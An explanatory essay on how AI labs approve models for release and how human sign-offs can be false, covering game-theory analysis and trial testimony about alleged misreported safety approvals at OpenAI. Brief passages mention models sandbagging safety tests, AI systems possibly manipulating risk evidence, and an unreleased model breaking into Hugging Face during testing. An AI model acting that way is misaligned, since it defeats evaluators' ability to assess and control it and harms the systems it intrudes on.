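# False claims of safety sign-off inside AI labs, and how to design reviews that resist them

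## How AI labs approve a model for release, and how a sign-off can be false

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. For instance, they check whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, or could break into well-defended computer systems without human guidance. Specialists run the tests, an internal group reads the results, and someone senior decides whether to release the model. The rest of the company learns of the outcome through a sign-off, which is a statement by a named person or body that the release may go ahead or that someone has done a required check. A safety gate is a point in the process that a model may not pass without a sign-off.

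A sign-off can pass through several people before anyone acts on it. The engineer who releases the model to customers may not have read any test results and may have only a manager's word that the safety group approved it. If the manager is wrong, the people releasing the model don't know that it lacks approval. Former officers and directors of OpenAI have alleged, some under oath, that the company's chief executive misstated such approvals in 2022 and 2023.

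Each of the three companies publishes a safety framework, a document that sets out which tests and safeguards a model needs before release and who decides. The law now covers some of the same matters. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its duties in California and the European Union, while keeping its older framework as the foundation.

### One release, step by step

OpenAI's procedure is the easiest to follow because the company has documented who hands what to whom. In 2022 and 2023, the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft, reviewed its models. The first Preparedness Framework introduced the Safety Advisory Group. AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, dates that framework to 18 December 2023 in its entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. Under the second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a release goes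 roughly as follows.

Before testing a model, OpenAI has to decide whether the framework covers it. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release outside the company. It also covers agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that substantially advance the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff will use them, and older models whose circumstances have changed so much that the existing paperwork no longer applies. Minor updates and smaller models derived from bigger ones are covered only if they are unexpectedly capable. The Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision in unclear cases.

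OpenAI then tests the model, mostly with automated tests. For each of these, it sets in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached a dangerous level. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, since a determined attacker would look for ways around the refusals. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. Staff gather the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.

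The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a closer look, which may involve outside experts or laboratory studies. The two thresholds are High and Critical. A model with High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with Critical capability opens a new kind of route to severe harm, and needs safeguards while it is still in development.

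If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which explains how the harm could occur, what safeguards are in place, how well they work, and how much risk remains. The group reads this report too. It may recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak and propose other conditions.

OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions. For major releases, OpenAI commits to publishing its test results and its reasons for releasing the model. It also commits to keeping an internal record of the group's decision and reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary, within limits for very sensitive material.

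Parts of this process are changing. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It was still rating models under the existing version two weeks later, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, named Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold, for cybersecurity. Who supplies the evidence is also disputed. The *Financial Times* reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says that its research leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for the separate risk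 areas, so anyone at OpenAI who wants to know whether "the safety work" on a model is finished may need to ask several people.

### Who decides at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of 8 July, gives two people the power to approve, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Internal experts draft a Risk Report on the company's models, colleagues criticise it, and the draft and comments go to these two. They decide whether the assessment is good enough and what follows for development and release. The board is informed afterwards, as is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects some of its directors.

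Approval works differently if a major reason for going ahead is that rival models make the danger unavoidable anyway, so that Anthropic's own contribution looks small. The board and the Trust must then both explicitly approve the report. The Trust can also demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic (2026) dates both powers to April in its log of the policy's versions.

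Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each new model. A model released in between gets its own published risk analysis if Anthropic judges it significantly more capable than the models it has already analysed. Approval of a Risk Report therefore doesn't prove that a particular model was approved. The officer must approve relevant release decisions, interpret the policy in doubtful cases and receive reports of violations, which is a lot of responsibility for one person. Staff can instead report violations to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer, and Anthropic sends complaints about the officer to a board member, among others. At least 200 employees receive each Risk Report without redactions.

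For now, this procedure is needed less often. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

Google DeepMind has a standing committee, the Launch Review forum, that approves model releases, and other reviews deal with the products that use the models, according to Google's (2026) yearly account of its responsible AI work. If a model reaches certain danger levels, which the company calls critical capability levels, staff must also write a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that the model is safe enough for its intended use. General release follows only if "the appropriate corporate governance body" reviews the safety case and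 approves (Google DeepMind, 2025). The current rules are in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026. That version added a section on governance, which one analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes as thin.

### Five ways a sign-off fails

The simplest false sign-off is a claim that the safety group gave an approval it never gave. For example, a product manager tells the launch team that the group cleared the model on Tuesday, when it did not meet that day. Even someone with the authority to release a model can make a false sign-off claim. OpenAI's leadership can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, so an executive with that power who says "I have decided to release it" is giving a real approval, even if the decision is unwise. But if he says "the group agreed" when it did not, the claim is false, and his listeners don't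 learn that the experts objected or were never asked.

People can also claim an exemption that nobody gave. For example, a team leader might tell his engineers that the safety group has waived review because the model is only a smaller copy of the last one, when the group has never discussed it. False exemption claims are hard to catch because real exemptions are common, and the engineers have heard true claims like this before. OpenAI's framework leaves out many small updates, and most models derived from a safe one need no further measures. At Anthropic, too, whether the company must publish a new analysis depends on a judgment about how much more capable a model is.

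A sign-off is empty when a reviewer approves a release without really checking it. For example, a reviewer might receive a ninety-page report at 4:50 and approve it at 4:58. The record will look perfect because the approval is real. This risk grows as releases become more frequent. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was releasing better models more often than ever, and that most releases might need few safeguards beyond those already in place. Reusing safeguards is sensible, but it turns much of the reviewer's work into confirming that earlier conclusions still hold, which is easy to do without examining the evidence.

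Sometimes the reviewers do their work properly but the evidence misleads them. For example, a safety group may approve a model based on tests that the team ran on an earlier, weaker version, even if nobody meant to deceive them. In an October 2024 review of its first year under its policy, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason in writing before it answers. The company had noted the gap in its internal report and thought the risk was low. Errors of this type make a model look safer than it is, because testers have not pushed it hard enough. The model itself may also distort the evidence. OpenAI lists "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently on safety tests than it would in real use, among the abilities it studies. Anthropic warns that once AI systems do much of the research behind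 a risk assessment, analysts will have to consider that the systems may have manipulated the evidence.

Finally, a release may skip review entirely. An engineer might swap a stronger model into an existing product without anyone filing a report, which leaves no sign-off to check. A review can also be scheduled too late. In mid-2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's monitoring was not running on that model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in Constantin's account, the company had underestimated what it could do. A review just before public launch would have come after the break-in.

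The labs have been moving some gates earlier. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google DeepMind had extended its safety case reviews to large internal rollouts of models at certain danger levels. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on review before the company's own staff start using a model. OpenAI goes furthest. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It was still writing the rules for this at the time. Adding gates also adds sign-offs that somebody has to believe or check.

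### Lies, mistakes and misunderstandings

Suppose a manager tells an engineer, "The safety group is fine with it," when the group has not approved anything. This could happen in at least three ways.

In one case, the manager is lying. He knows that the group has not looked at the model and wants the engineer to think it has. In another, he is mistaken because he has confused the model with last month's, which the group did approve. In a third, he and the head of the group honestly misunderstood each other. He asked whether Thursday was all right, meaning the launch, and she said yes, thinking he meant the meeting.

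The engineer hears the same words in the same confident tone whether the manager's claim of sign-off is true, mistaken or a lie. His sincerity doesn't help her tell whether the claim is true, because a mistaken manager is also sincere. Knowing that he is generally truthful makes a lie less likely, but he could still be mistaken. The case is less clear when a manager hasn't checked, hopes the claim is true, and makes it because the launch is tomorrow. He might have trouble saying which of the three applies to him.

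The labs' procedures can easily cause honest confusion about what was approved. At OpenAI, "safety cleared it" could mean that the Safety Advisory Group found the model below the danger thresholds, that it found the safeguards sufficient and recommended release, or that leadership approved the release after the group had advised against it. Someone in a hurry may say only "cleared" without specifying which, and the next person may repeat it with a little more certainty.

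For the engineer's purposes, a false sign-off claim is a statement that someone gave an approval or exemption when no one did, whatever the speaker believed. A model released without its review is equally untested whether the manager lied or was mistaken, and she has to decide what to do before anyone has established which. Intent does matter to a board deciding whether to keep an executive, and it may matter to a court. It also affects what happens when somebody checks, because a mistaken manager will probably be glad of the correction, while a liar has a reason to steer the engineer away from the safety group or to have an answer ready. The broad definition also makes it easier to check. If the term covered only lies, asking the safety group to confirm a sign-off would amount to calling a colleague a liar, and few people would ask.

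## Theory: why a relayed approval is weak evidence, and how false ones do lasting damage

A relayed approval is one heard from someone other than the person or body that gave it, as when an engineer's manager tells her that the safety group approved a model. How much she should trust this report depends largely on how often he would say "approved" when it wasn't true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this precise.

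### How much the manager's word proves

Suppose the safety group approves 900 of 1,000 releases. The manager passes on every real approval, but he also says "approved" for half of the other 100, out of dishonesty or confusion. The engineer therefore hears "approved" 950 times, and 50 of those reports are false. Hearing "approved" should raise her confidence that the group approved a release from 90% to about 95% (900/950).

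Suppose she asks the safety group herself, and its answers are wrong 1% of the time. The group confirms 891 of the 900 real approvals and mistakenly confirms one of the 100 others, so after a "yes" she can be about 99.9% confident (891/892) that the approval is real. The other nine approved releases get a mistaken "no" and have to wait while someone sorts it out. In direct confirmation like this, she asks the supposed approver through a channel that the manager doesn't control, much as auditors write to a company's bank instead of taking the company's word for its balance. If the manager passes her question along, she only gets another relayed approval.

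In odds form, the same calculation starts at 9 to 1 in favor of approval. The manager is twice as likely to say "approved" when it is true as when it is false, so his word doubles the odds to 18 to 1. The group's word would instead multiply the starting odds by 99. These multipliers stay the same when the starting odds change, so direct confirmation matters most for contentious releases, where approval is less certain. If the starting odds are even, the manager's word raises the engineer's confidence to 67%, while the group's raises it to 99%.

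A manager's track record is a poor guide to how strong their word is as evidence. A manager who said "approved" about every model, without asking anybody, would be right 90% of the time and would probably have a good reputation. Repetition misleads people too. If three colleagues tell the engineer that the group approved the model, but all heard it from the manager, the odds that it was approved are still 18 to 1. If she counts them as three independent witnesses, she will think the odds are 72 to 1.

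This all assumes that the manager says "approved" in half of the cases where it isn't true. If he did so in only one case in 20, his word would raise her confidence to 99.4%, and asking the group would add little. But she rarely knows how often he does this, and he probably does it more when he badly wants the launch.

### Talk that nobody can check, and records that anybody can

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener can't verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a well-informed sender whose message influences a receiver's decision, when the two want somewhat different things. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* lecture notes explain that complete honesty is possible if the two want the same thing, and that talk is worthless if their interests are directly opposed. When their interests partly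 align, the sender reveals only roughly what he knows.

For instance, suppose a model's readiness is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the engineer wants the scale of the release to match it. The manager wants the release ten points bigger than that. (Each person's loss is the square of the distance between the release and what they want.) If she believed exact figures, he would add ten to each one. She would learn to subtract ten, and he would add more. He can credibly tell her only whether readiness is below or above 30. At exactly 30, he would like a release of 40. "Not ready" would lead her to choose 15 and "ready" would lead her to choose 65, which are equally far from 40, so he gains nothing by lying. "Ready" therefore covers everything from 30 to 100, and a model that barely passed gets the same report as an excellent one. If he wanted the release 25 points bigger, he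 could tell her nothing she would believe.

Adding people to the chain doesn't generally help. In *Hierarchical cheap talk*, Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013) analysed messages that pass through several intermediaries, each with an interest in the final decision. When everyone follows a fixed rule about what to pass on, intermediaries cannot improve the information, and their order makes no difference. Neither result holds if some of them randomise what they pass on, but a lab could hardly base a release procedure on random reporting.

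The outcome is very different when the listener can verify what she hears. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a sales game in which a salesman may hide facts about his product but cannot misstate them. The buyer assumes that anything he hides is bad. A salesman with excellent results therefore shows them, and one with good results has to show his too, or the buyer will assume they are as bad as the worst. By the same reasoning, every salesman ends up disclosing everything. Similarly, if every approval leaves a signed record, the engineer can treat "approved" without a record as "not approved", and a manager with a real approval has good reason to show her the record.

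Milgrom notes that the assumption is strong, since the buyer must be able to tell when the salesman is hiding something. It fails for exemption claims if exempt releases leave no record, because a missing record then fits a true exemption as well as a false one. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts, and finds that the salesman picks the most flattering ones. If a launch meeting has time for only three slides from a ninety-page test report, the people attending should expect the three most flattering.

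*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as the two ends of a continuum. Most claims of approval inside a company fall between them, because colleagues could check the claim with some effort and most people dislike lying.

### When a false claim pays

Game theorists have studied inspection since the 1960s, when they began analysing arms control. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys models in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may be tempted to break the rules. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analyses ticket inspection on Munich's public transport. A passenger without a ticket saves the fare but risks the fine, so cheating stops paying once the chance of inspection exceeds the fare divided by the fine. If the fare is 3 euros and the fine is 60, inspectors have to check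 more than one passenger in 20.

Falsely claiming sign-off is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being checked exceeds the gain divided by the loss if caught. For example, if a manager gains 10 from an early launch and would lose 100 if caught, colleagues need to check more than 10% of his claims. This assumes that a check always exposes a false claim. If checks expose only half of them, colleagues need to check more than 20%.

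Under this rule, checks after the release may fail to deter senior people. An executive whom nobody can easily punish might gain 10 from a false claim and lose only 5 if caught. The chance of detection would have to exceed 10/5, or 2, which is impossible however frequent the checks are. Checks before the release can deter him, because he gains nothing if the claim is exposed in time. In Avenhaus's arms-control game, too, the violator profits only if he escapes detection. The chance of detection must then exceed the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, which for this executive is 10/15, or two-thirds.

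Checks also need to be hard to predict. In 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of the ticket inspectors. Avenhaus found that the rate of inspection was about right, and suggested that habitual fare dodgers were recognising the inspectors before they could check tickets. A manager who knows which approvals nobody confirms can similarly avoid detection by falsely claiming only those. The checking policy can still be public, however. In Avenhaus's game-theory model of inspections with false alarms, inspectors cannot eliminate violations if they decide case by case whether to look, but the party being inspected complies if they always look and credibly announce in advance how sensitive their checks will be.

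These models leave out much of human behaviour. Avenhaus sets morality aside. He mentions passengers who forgot their monthly pass, but says that including them hardly changes the results for tickets. Honest error matters more in a lab. The threat of punishment can't deter a manager who believes what he is saying, and it may make him slower to admit a mistake. The models also leave out loyalty. Someone with nothing to gain may pass on an approval he doubts because his boss asked him to, and an engineer may feel too loyal to check it.

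People also respond less to incentives than the formula suggests. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Experimental study of Compliance and leverage* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006), participants moved between groups with different inspection rates and fines, depending on whether they had complied before. Their compliance changed less sharply than the theory predicted, so the threshold is best treated as a rough guide to when people start to be tempted to break the rules.

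Reviewers may also collude with the people they review. In Jean Tirole's 1986 model of hierarchy, an owner relies on a supervisor to report on a worker, but the supervisor and worker can agree to misreport. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds an earlier deal, in which the worker pays the supervisor not to monitor. In a lab, a reviewer might sign off without checking the work in return for goodwill or an easier life. Confirming the sign-off with the reviewer won't catch this, because he will truthfully say that he signed.

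### Why three signatures may be worth one

Requiring more signatures catches more faults only to the extent that the signers check independently, without being told each other's results. Suppose, again as an illustration, that three people must sign and each catches half of all faults. If they work independently, all three miss a fault 12.5% of the time (½ × ½ × ½). If the second and third sign because they trust the first, they miss every fault the first one misses, which is 50%. Even if they rely on the first signer only half the time, all three miss 31% of faults.

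Engineers have the same problem with safety equipment. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, distinguishes redundancy from independence. The chance that two barriers both fail is c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂, where c is the chance that a shared cause defeats both and q₁ and q₂ are the chances that each fails for its own reasons. If each fails once in 100 times and there is no shared cause, both fail once in 10,000 times. Adding a shared cause that occurs once in 1,000 times raises that to about 11 times in 10,000. In an AI lab, the shared cause could be a misleading test report that all the signers read.

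People who never confer can still make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain, because people with similar training make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. The paper warns that this problem is worse among AI models used to check one another, and that the models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. This matters for labs that use several protections in case one fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that this approach, called defence in depth, is among OpenAI's stated principles.

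Extra signers can even make a review less reliable. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards at nuclear facilities may reduce security, because guards can share a common failure, leave the work to one another, or take more risks because they believe they are well protected. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards affect each other's performance in ways that spare machine parts do not, and extended the point to virtually any safety-critical task. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. If each of three signers relaxes because the other two are there, and catches only 20% of faults, together they miss 51%, slightly more than one careful signer would miss alone. Hospital researchers have measured how double checks fail in practice.

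### How false claims wear a review down

The immediate damage from a false claim is the release of a model that the reviewers rejected or never saw. This happened in 50 of the 1,000 imaginary releases, and those 50 would probably be worse than average, because a manager has most reason to invent an approval when the review would be slow or likely to end in refusal. Avenhaus describes a similar pattern in arms control, with violations concentrated where violators gain the most.

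A false approval usually causes no visible harm, because most models would have passed review. Engineers who know about it may conclude that review is optional. They also see that nobody checked, so they think they are less likely to be caught if they do the same, which weakens deterrence. Teams that still wait for review lose time relative to teams that skip it.

False approvals also make the records less reliable. Reviewers reuse earlier conclusions, so one false approval can support several later releases. If 95% of recorded approvals are genuine and a decision rests on ten of them, the chance that all ten are genuine is only about 60%, assuming the errors are unrelated. Once someone discovers a false record, reviewers need to check the others too, because they don't know which to trust.

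Finally, checking comes to look like an accusation. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) found in four experiments that when advisers disclose a conflict of interest, people trust the advice less but also worry that rejecting it will signal distrust. Writing in the Los Angeles Times, Sah gave figures from one experiment in which passengers could choose a lottery. With no advice, 8% chose it. When a man advised them to take it, 20% did, and when he added that he would get a bonus if they took it, 42% did, even though they said they trusted him less. The passengers were taking advice from a stranger rather than confirming an approval with a colleague, but an engineer who doubts her manager has at least as much reason to avoid insulting him.

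The manager also draws a conclusion from her question. Suppose engineers confirm 5% of approvals from people they trust and 50% from people they suspect. Being checked then multiplies the odds that he is under suspicion by ten, so he is right to take it personally. If engineers confirmed every approval, he could not infer from the question whether they suspected him.

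## What witnesses and documents say happened at OpenAI

OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all employees threatened to quit, and five days later he had his job back. Most public evidence about false sign-off claims at OpenAI comes from later attempts to explain that week. Reporters interviewed the people involved, and in spring 2026 several of them testified in Oakland, California, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and now owns a competitor, xAI. He argued that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, and his lawyers used the firing to attack Altman's honesty.

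Three of the complaints against Altman concern the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), OpenAI's joint review body with Microsoft. Two rest mainly on what insiders told reporters, and the third comes from a deposition, a witness's sworn answers to lawyers' questions before trial.

### Three enhancements and one approval

In the winter of 2022, before GPT-4 was public, Altman reportedly told OpenAI's directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the papers and found that the DSB had approved only one.

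This account comes from a book about Altman by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, which DeepLearning.AI summarises in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Al-Sibai reports in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* that Hagey drew on dozens of interviews with insiders. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger thezvi called her article on the firing by far the best-researched account, though he had already published a similar story and was pleased to see it confirmed.

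Hagey's sources were not under oath. Toner, also not under oath, made a broader complaint in her own name on a podcast in May 2024. She said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes "on multiple occasions", Fortune (2024) reported. The DSB's papers would be better evidence than anyone's description of them.

Toner asked for the record, and it helped that she asked about all three enhancements. If she had checked only one at random, she would have had a one-in-three chance of choosing the approved one, and might then have believed the claims about the other two. People who check only a sample of approvals can easily miss a false claim bundled with a true one.

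Altman may have been mistaken. Someone might have told him that the DSB had discussed all three enhancements and liked them, and he might have taken that for approval. The DSB's own procedures may have made such confusion more likely. Toner later testified that the DSB's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to The Verge's live coverage of the trial (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). That suggests they were fairly slapdash at the start.

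The direction of an executive's errors can help distinguish confusion from dishonesty. An executive who is merely confused about approvals should sometimes tell the board that a feature is still waiting when the DSB has already cleared it. Toner's complaint about repeated inaccuracies is therefore some evidence against simple confusion, but not strong evidence, because directors have little reason to remember errors that made a product look less ready than it was.

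### Microsoft's test in India

Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India before its release, without the DSB's approval. Windows Central, relaying the Wall Street Journal's report, says an independent director learned of the test from an employee after a board meeting. Altman had been at the meeting but had not mentioned the test.

The best evidence that the test happened is Microsoft's confirmation. Its spokesperson, Frank Shaw, first told the New York Times that the tests in India had not used GPT-4. The company later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 there on Bing, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing*.

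The confusion may be partly because Indian users had been trying Microsoft's chatbots for years. According to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*, Microsoft said in 2023 that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models. Both statements can be true if Microsoft later put GPT-4 into a feature that people were already using. Reviewers can easily miss a change like that because there is no new product to review.

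Microsoft skipped the safety review for this test, and the complaint against Altman is that he didn't tell the board. This would count as concealment only if he knew about the test by the time of the meeting. The reports don't describe anyone claiming that the DSB had approved the test.

Toner could ask for documents about the GPT-4 enhancements because Altman had told her there were approvals. The directors couldn't ask about the India test because nobody had told them about it, and they found out only when an employee happened to mention it. Toner testified that she was used to the board being uninformed and that she had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media*.

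The sworn evidence about India is muddled. Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified in a deposition that Altman had been dishonest about the launch of GPT-4 Turbo. Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports that she said he had wrongly claimed OpenAI's legal department had exempted the model from review before its launch in India. But OpenAI didn't announce GPT-4 Turbo until November 2023, long after the India test. Either McCauley or the reporter seems to have mixed up the test with the separate claim about the legal department that Murati describes.

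It is also unclear how much danger the test created. Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, much of that time on AI safety, thought the India model posed no great risk. She had no obvious reason to play down the risk, since she left after OpenAI dissolved her team and she testified for Musk's side. She doesn't seem to have been biased toward Musk either, since she had signed the employees' letter asking for Altman's return and told the court that xAI's approach to safety was probably worse than OpenAI's.

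She may well be right about the risk, since most models would pass a review. But a company that tests a model on the public doesn't always notice what goes wrong. A Microsoft executive wrote on Twitter in 2023 that the company's chatbot, code-named Sydney, had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback" of the kind then in the news. Semafor reported that early testers had complained, and he acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. Nobody has established whether those testers were using GPT-4.

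### An exemption from the legal department

Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, and briefly its chief executive the week Altman was fired. On 6 May 2026, the jury watched her video deposition. She said Altman had once told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

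Murati testified that after speaking with Altman she checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's general counsel. Kwon's account differed from Altman's, and she sent the model through the DSB anyway.

This is the best-supported of the three episodes. Murati described under oath two conversations she took part in. Her evidence is weaker on what Altman believed, because she wasn't present for any conversation he had with the legal department. He could have invented the exemption, misheard a lawyer, or spoken to a lawyer who knew less than Kwon. In each case his claim of an exemption would have been false, provided that Kwon was right about his own department's position.

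Altman had said the exemption came from the legal department, so Murati checked directly with Kwon, the head of that department. Her check depended on Kwon being willing to contradict Altman, who was chief executive and their boss.

Sending the model to the DSB was a sensible way to handle the disagreement, because Murati didn't have to work out who was right or accuse anyone of lying. The company lost some time on an unnecessary review if the exemption was real, but avoided releasing the model without a required review if it wasn't.

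Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, called David Schizer of Columbia Law School as an expert on nonprofit governance and asked him to suppose that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review after falsely telling others that it needed none. According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. McCauley's testimony suggests that GPT-4 Turbo is the model Murati was talking about. If so, Murati's account contradicts half of Molo's premise, because in her account the model did go through review.

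Schizer's opinion doesn't help establish what happened, because he was answering hypothetical questions. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and he estimated he had earned at least $300,000 so far. But his point about the false statement would apply even if Murati stopped it from having any effect. A board relies on its chief executive for much of what it knows and would want to know that he had misreported a legal decision.

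Murati said that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related", and she did not present the episode as a safety scandal. She said she had wanted him to lead clearly and stop undermining her. She complained that he would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to a Reuters report in The Standard. She also wanted him to remain chief executive, and in 2023 she pressed the directors to explain more fully why they had fired him.

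Murati's testimony is more credible in one respect because she wanted Altman to stay, and so had less reason to invent a story against him. Her support also suggests that she didn't think the false claim was serious enough to cost him his job.

### Altman's answers

Altman testified on 12 May 2026. Molo began his cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy, and Altman said he believed so. When asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said there were surely times in his life when he had not, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). He agreed that people had called him a liar.

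Molo then named Murati, Toner, McCauley and Ilya Sutskever as witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, had voted to fire Altman. Altman said he wasn't aware of what the four had said but did not agree, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). He blamed his firing on miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. When Molo reminded him that the board had accused him of not being consistently candid, he said he doubted "that was the full reason" and that the directors had asked him to come back the next morning, according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026).

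McCauley also testified that other people at OpenAI were copying Altman's dishonesty, and that this had produced what she called a toxic culture. Such copying is roughly how one would expect false claims to gradually weaken a review. But an outside director sees only a small part of a company, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Altman denied having fostered a "toxic culture of lying".

These are general denials. In the accounts of his cross-examination by The Mendocino Voice and Daily Journal, Altman doesn't give his own version of the GPT-4 enhancements, the India test or the conversation about the legal department. That is not an admission, because a witness under cross-examination answers what the lawyer asks, and Molo mostly asked about his honesty in general. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, reminded the jury during the cross-examination that lawyers' questions are not evidence.

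A review of the firing by the law firm WilmerHale, conducted for OpenAI, gives some support to Altman's explanation. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm concluded that the directors fired Altman because their relationship with him had broken down and they no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety or security. It also found that they were entitled to fire him, but that his conduct did not require it.

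Toner had similarly told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023, soon after the firing, that it was about a lack of trust and not AI safety (Fortune, 2023). These statements are compatible with the allegations about sign-offs, because a director who can't believe what the chief executive tells her about safety reviews has lost trust in him, even if she has no particular worry about the model. WilmerHale's published conclusion explains why the board fired Altman, but it doesn't settle whether he was right about the three enhancements or the legal exemption.

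Shivon Zilis, a former director, complained at the trial that the law firm had not told the public what really happened. She is not a neutral critic, since she works for Neuralink, another of Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children. But outsiders who can read only a published summary, without the underlying evidence, are like an engineer who hears "approved" and can't see the record.

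Altman's defenders can also point to how the board fired him. According to Field and Lopatto (2026), Toner acknowledged in her deposition that the directors had neither let Altman tell his side nor pulled his personnel file. Murati testified that the board had not followed a process anyone could trust. If the directors had put each allegation to Altman in 2023, while memories were fresh, there might now be a specific answer to each.

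### What the trial decided

On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had waited too long to sue and rejected his case. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. She said there was substantial evidence for the finding and she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot", according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

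The verdict doesn't show whether the jurors believed Murati, Toner, McCauley or Altman, because they never reached the merits of Musk's claims (Gulf News, 2026). Even if they had, they would have been deciding whether OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. They could have ruled for either side whether or not they believed the stories about the DSB.

The allegations about safety reviews came up mostly because Molo wanted to show that Altman was unreliable. He returned to the theme in his closing argument, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. OpenAI's closing dealt with whether Musk had attached any conditions to his donations. Its lawyers could win without disproving any claim about the DSB, so they had little reason to discuss what Kwon had told Murati.

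### How much weight the testimony can bear

Almost everyone who testified had something to gain or lose. Musk was seeking $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft for OpenAI's charitable arm, and OpenAI argued that he was trying to hurt a competitor. Toner and McCauley had voted to fire Altman and have an interest in showing that they were right. Murati now runs her own AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. Altman was defending his job, since Musk wanted the court to remove him.

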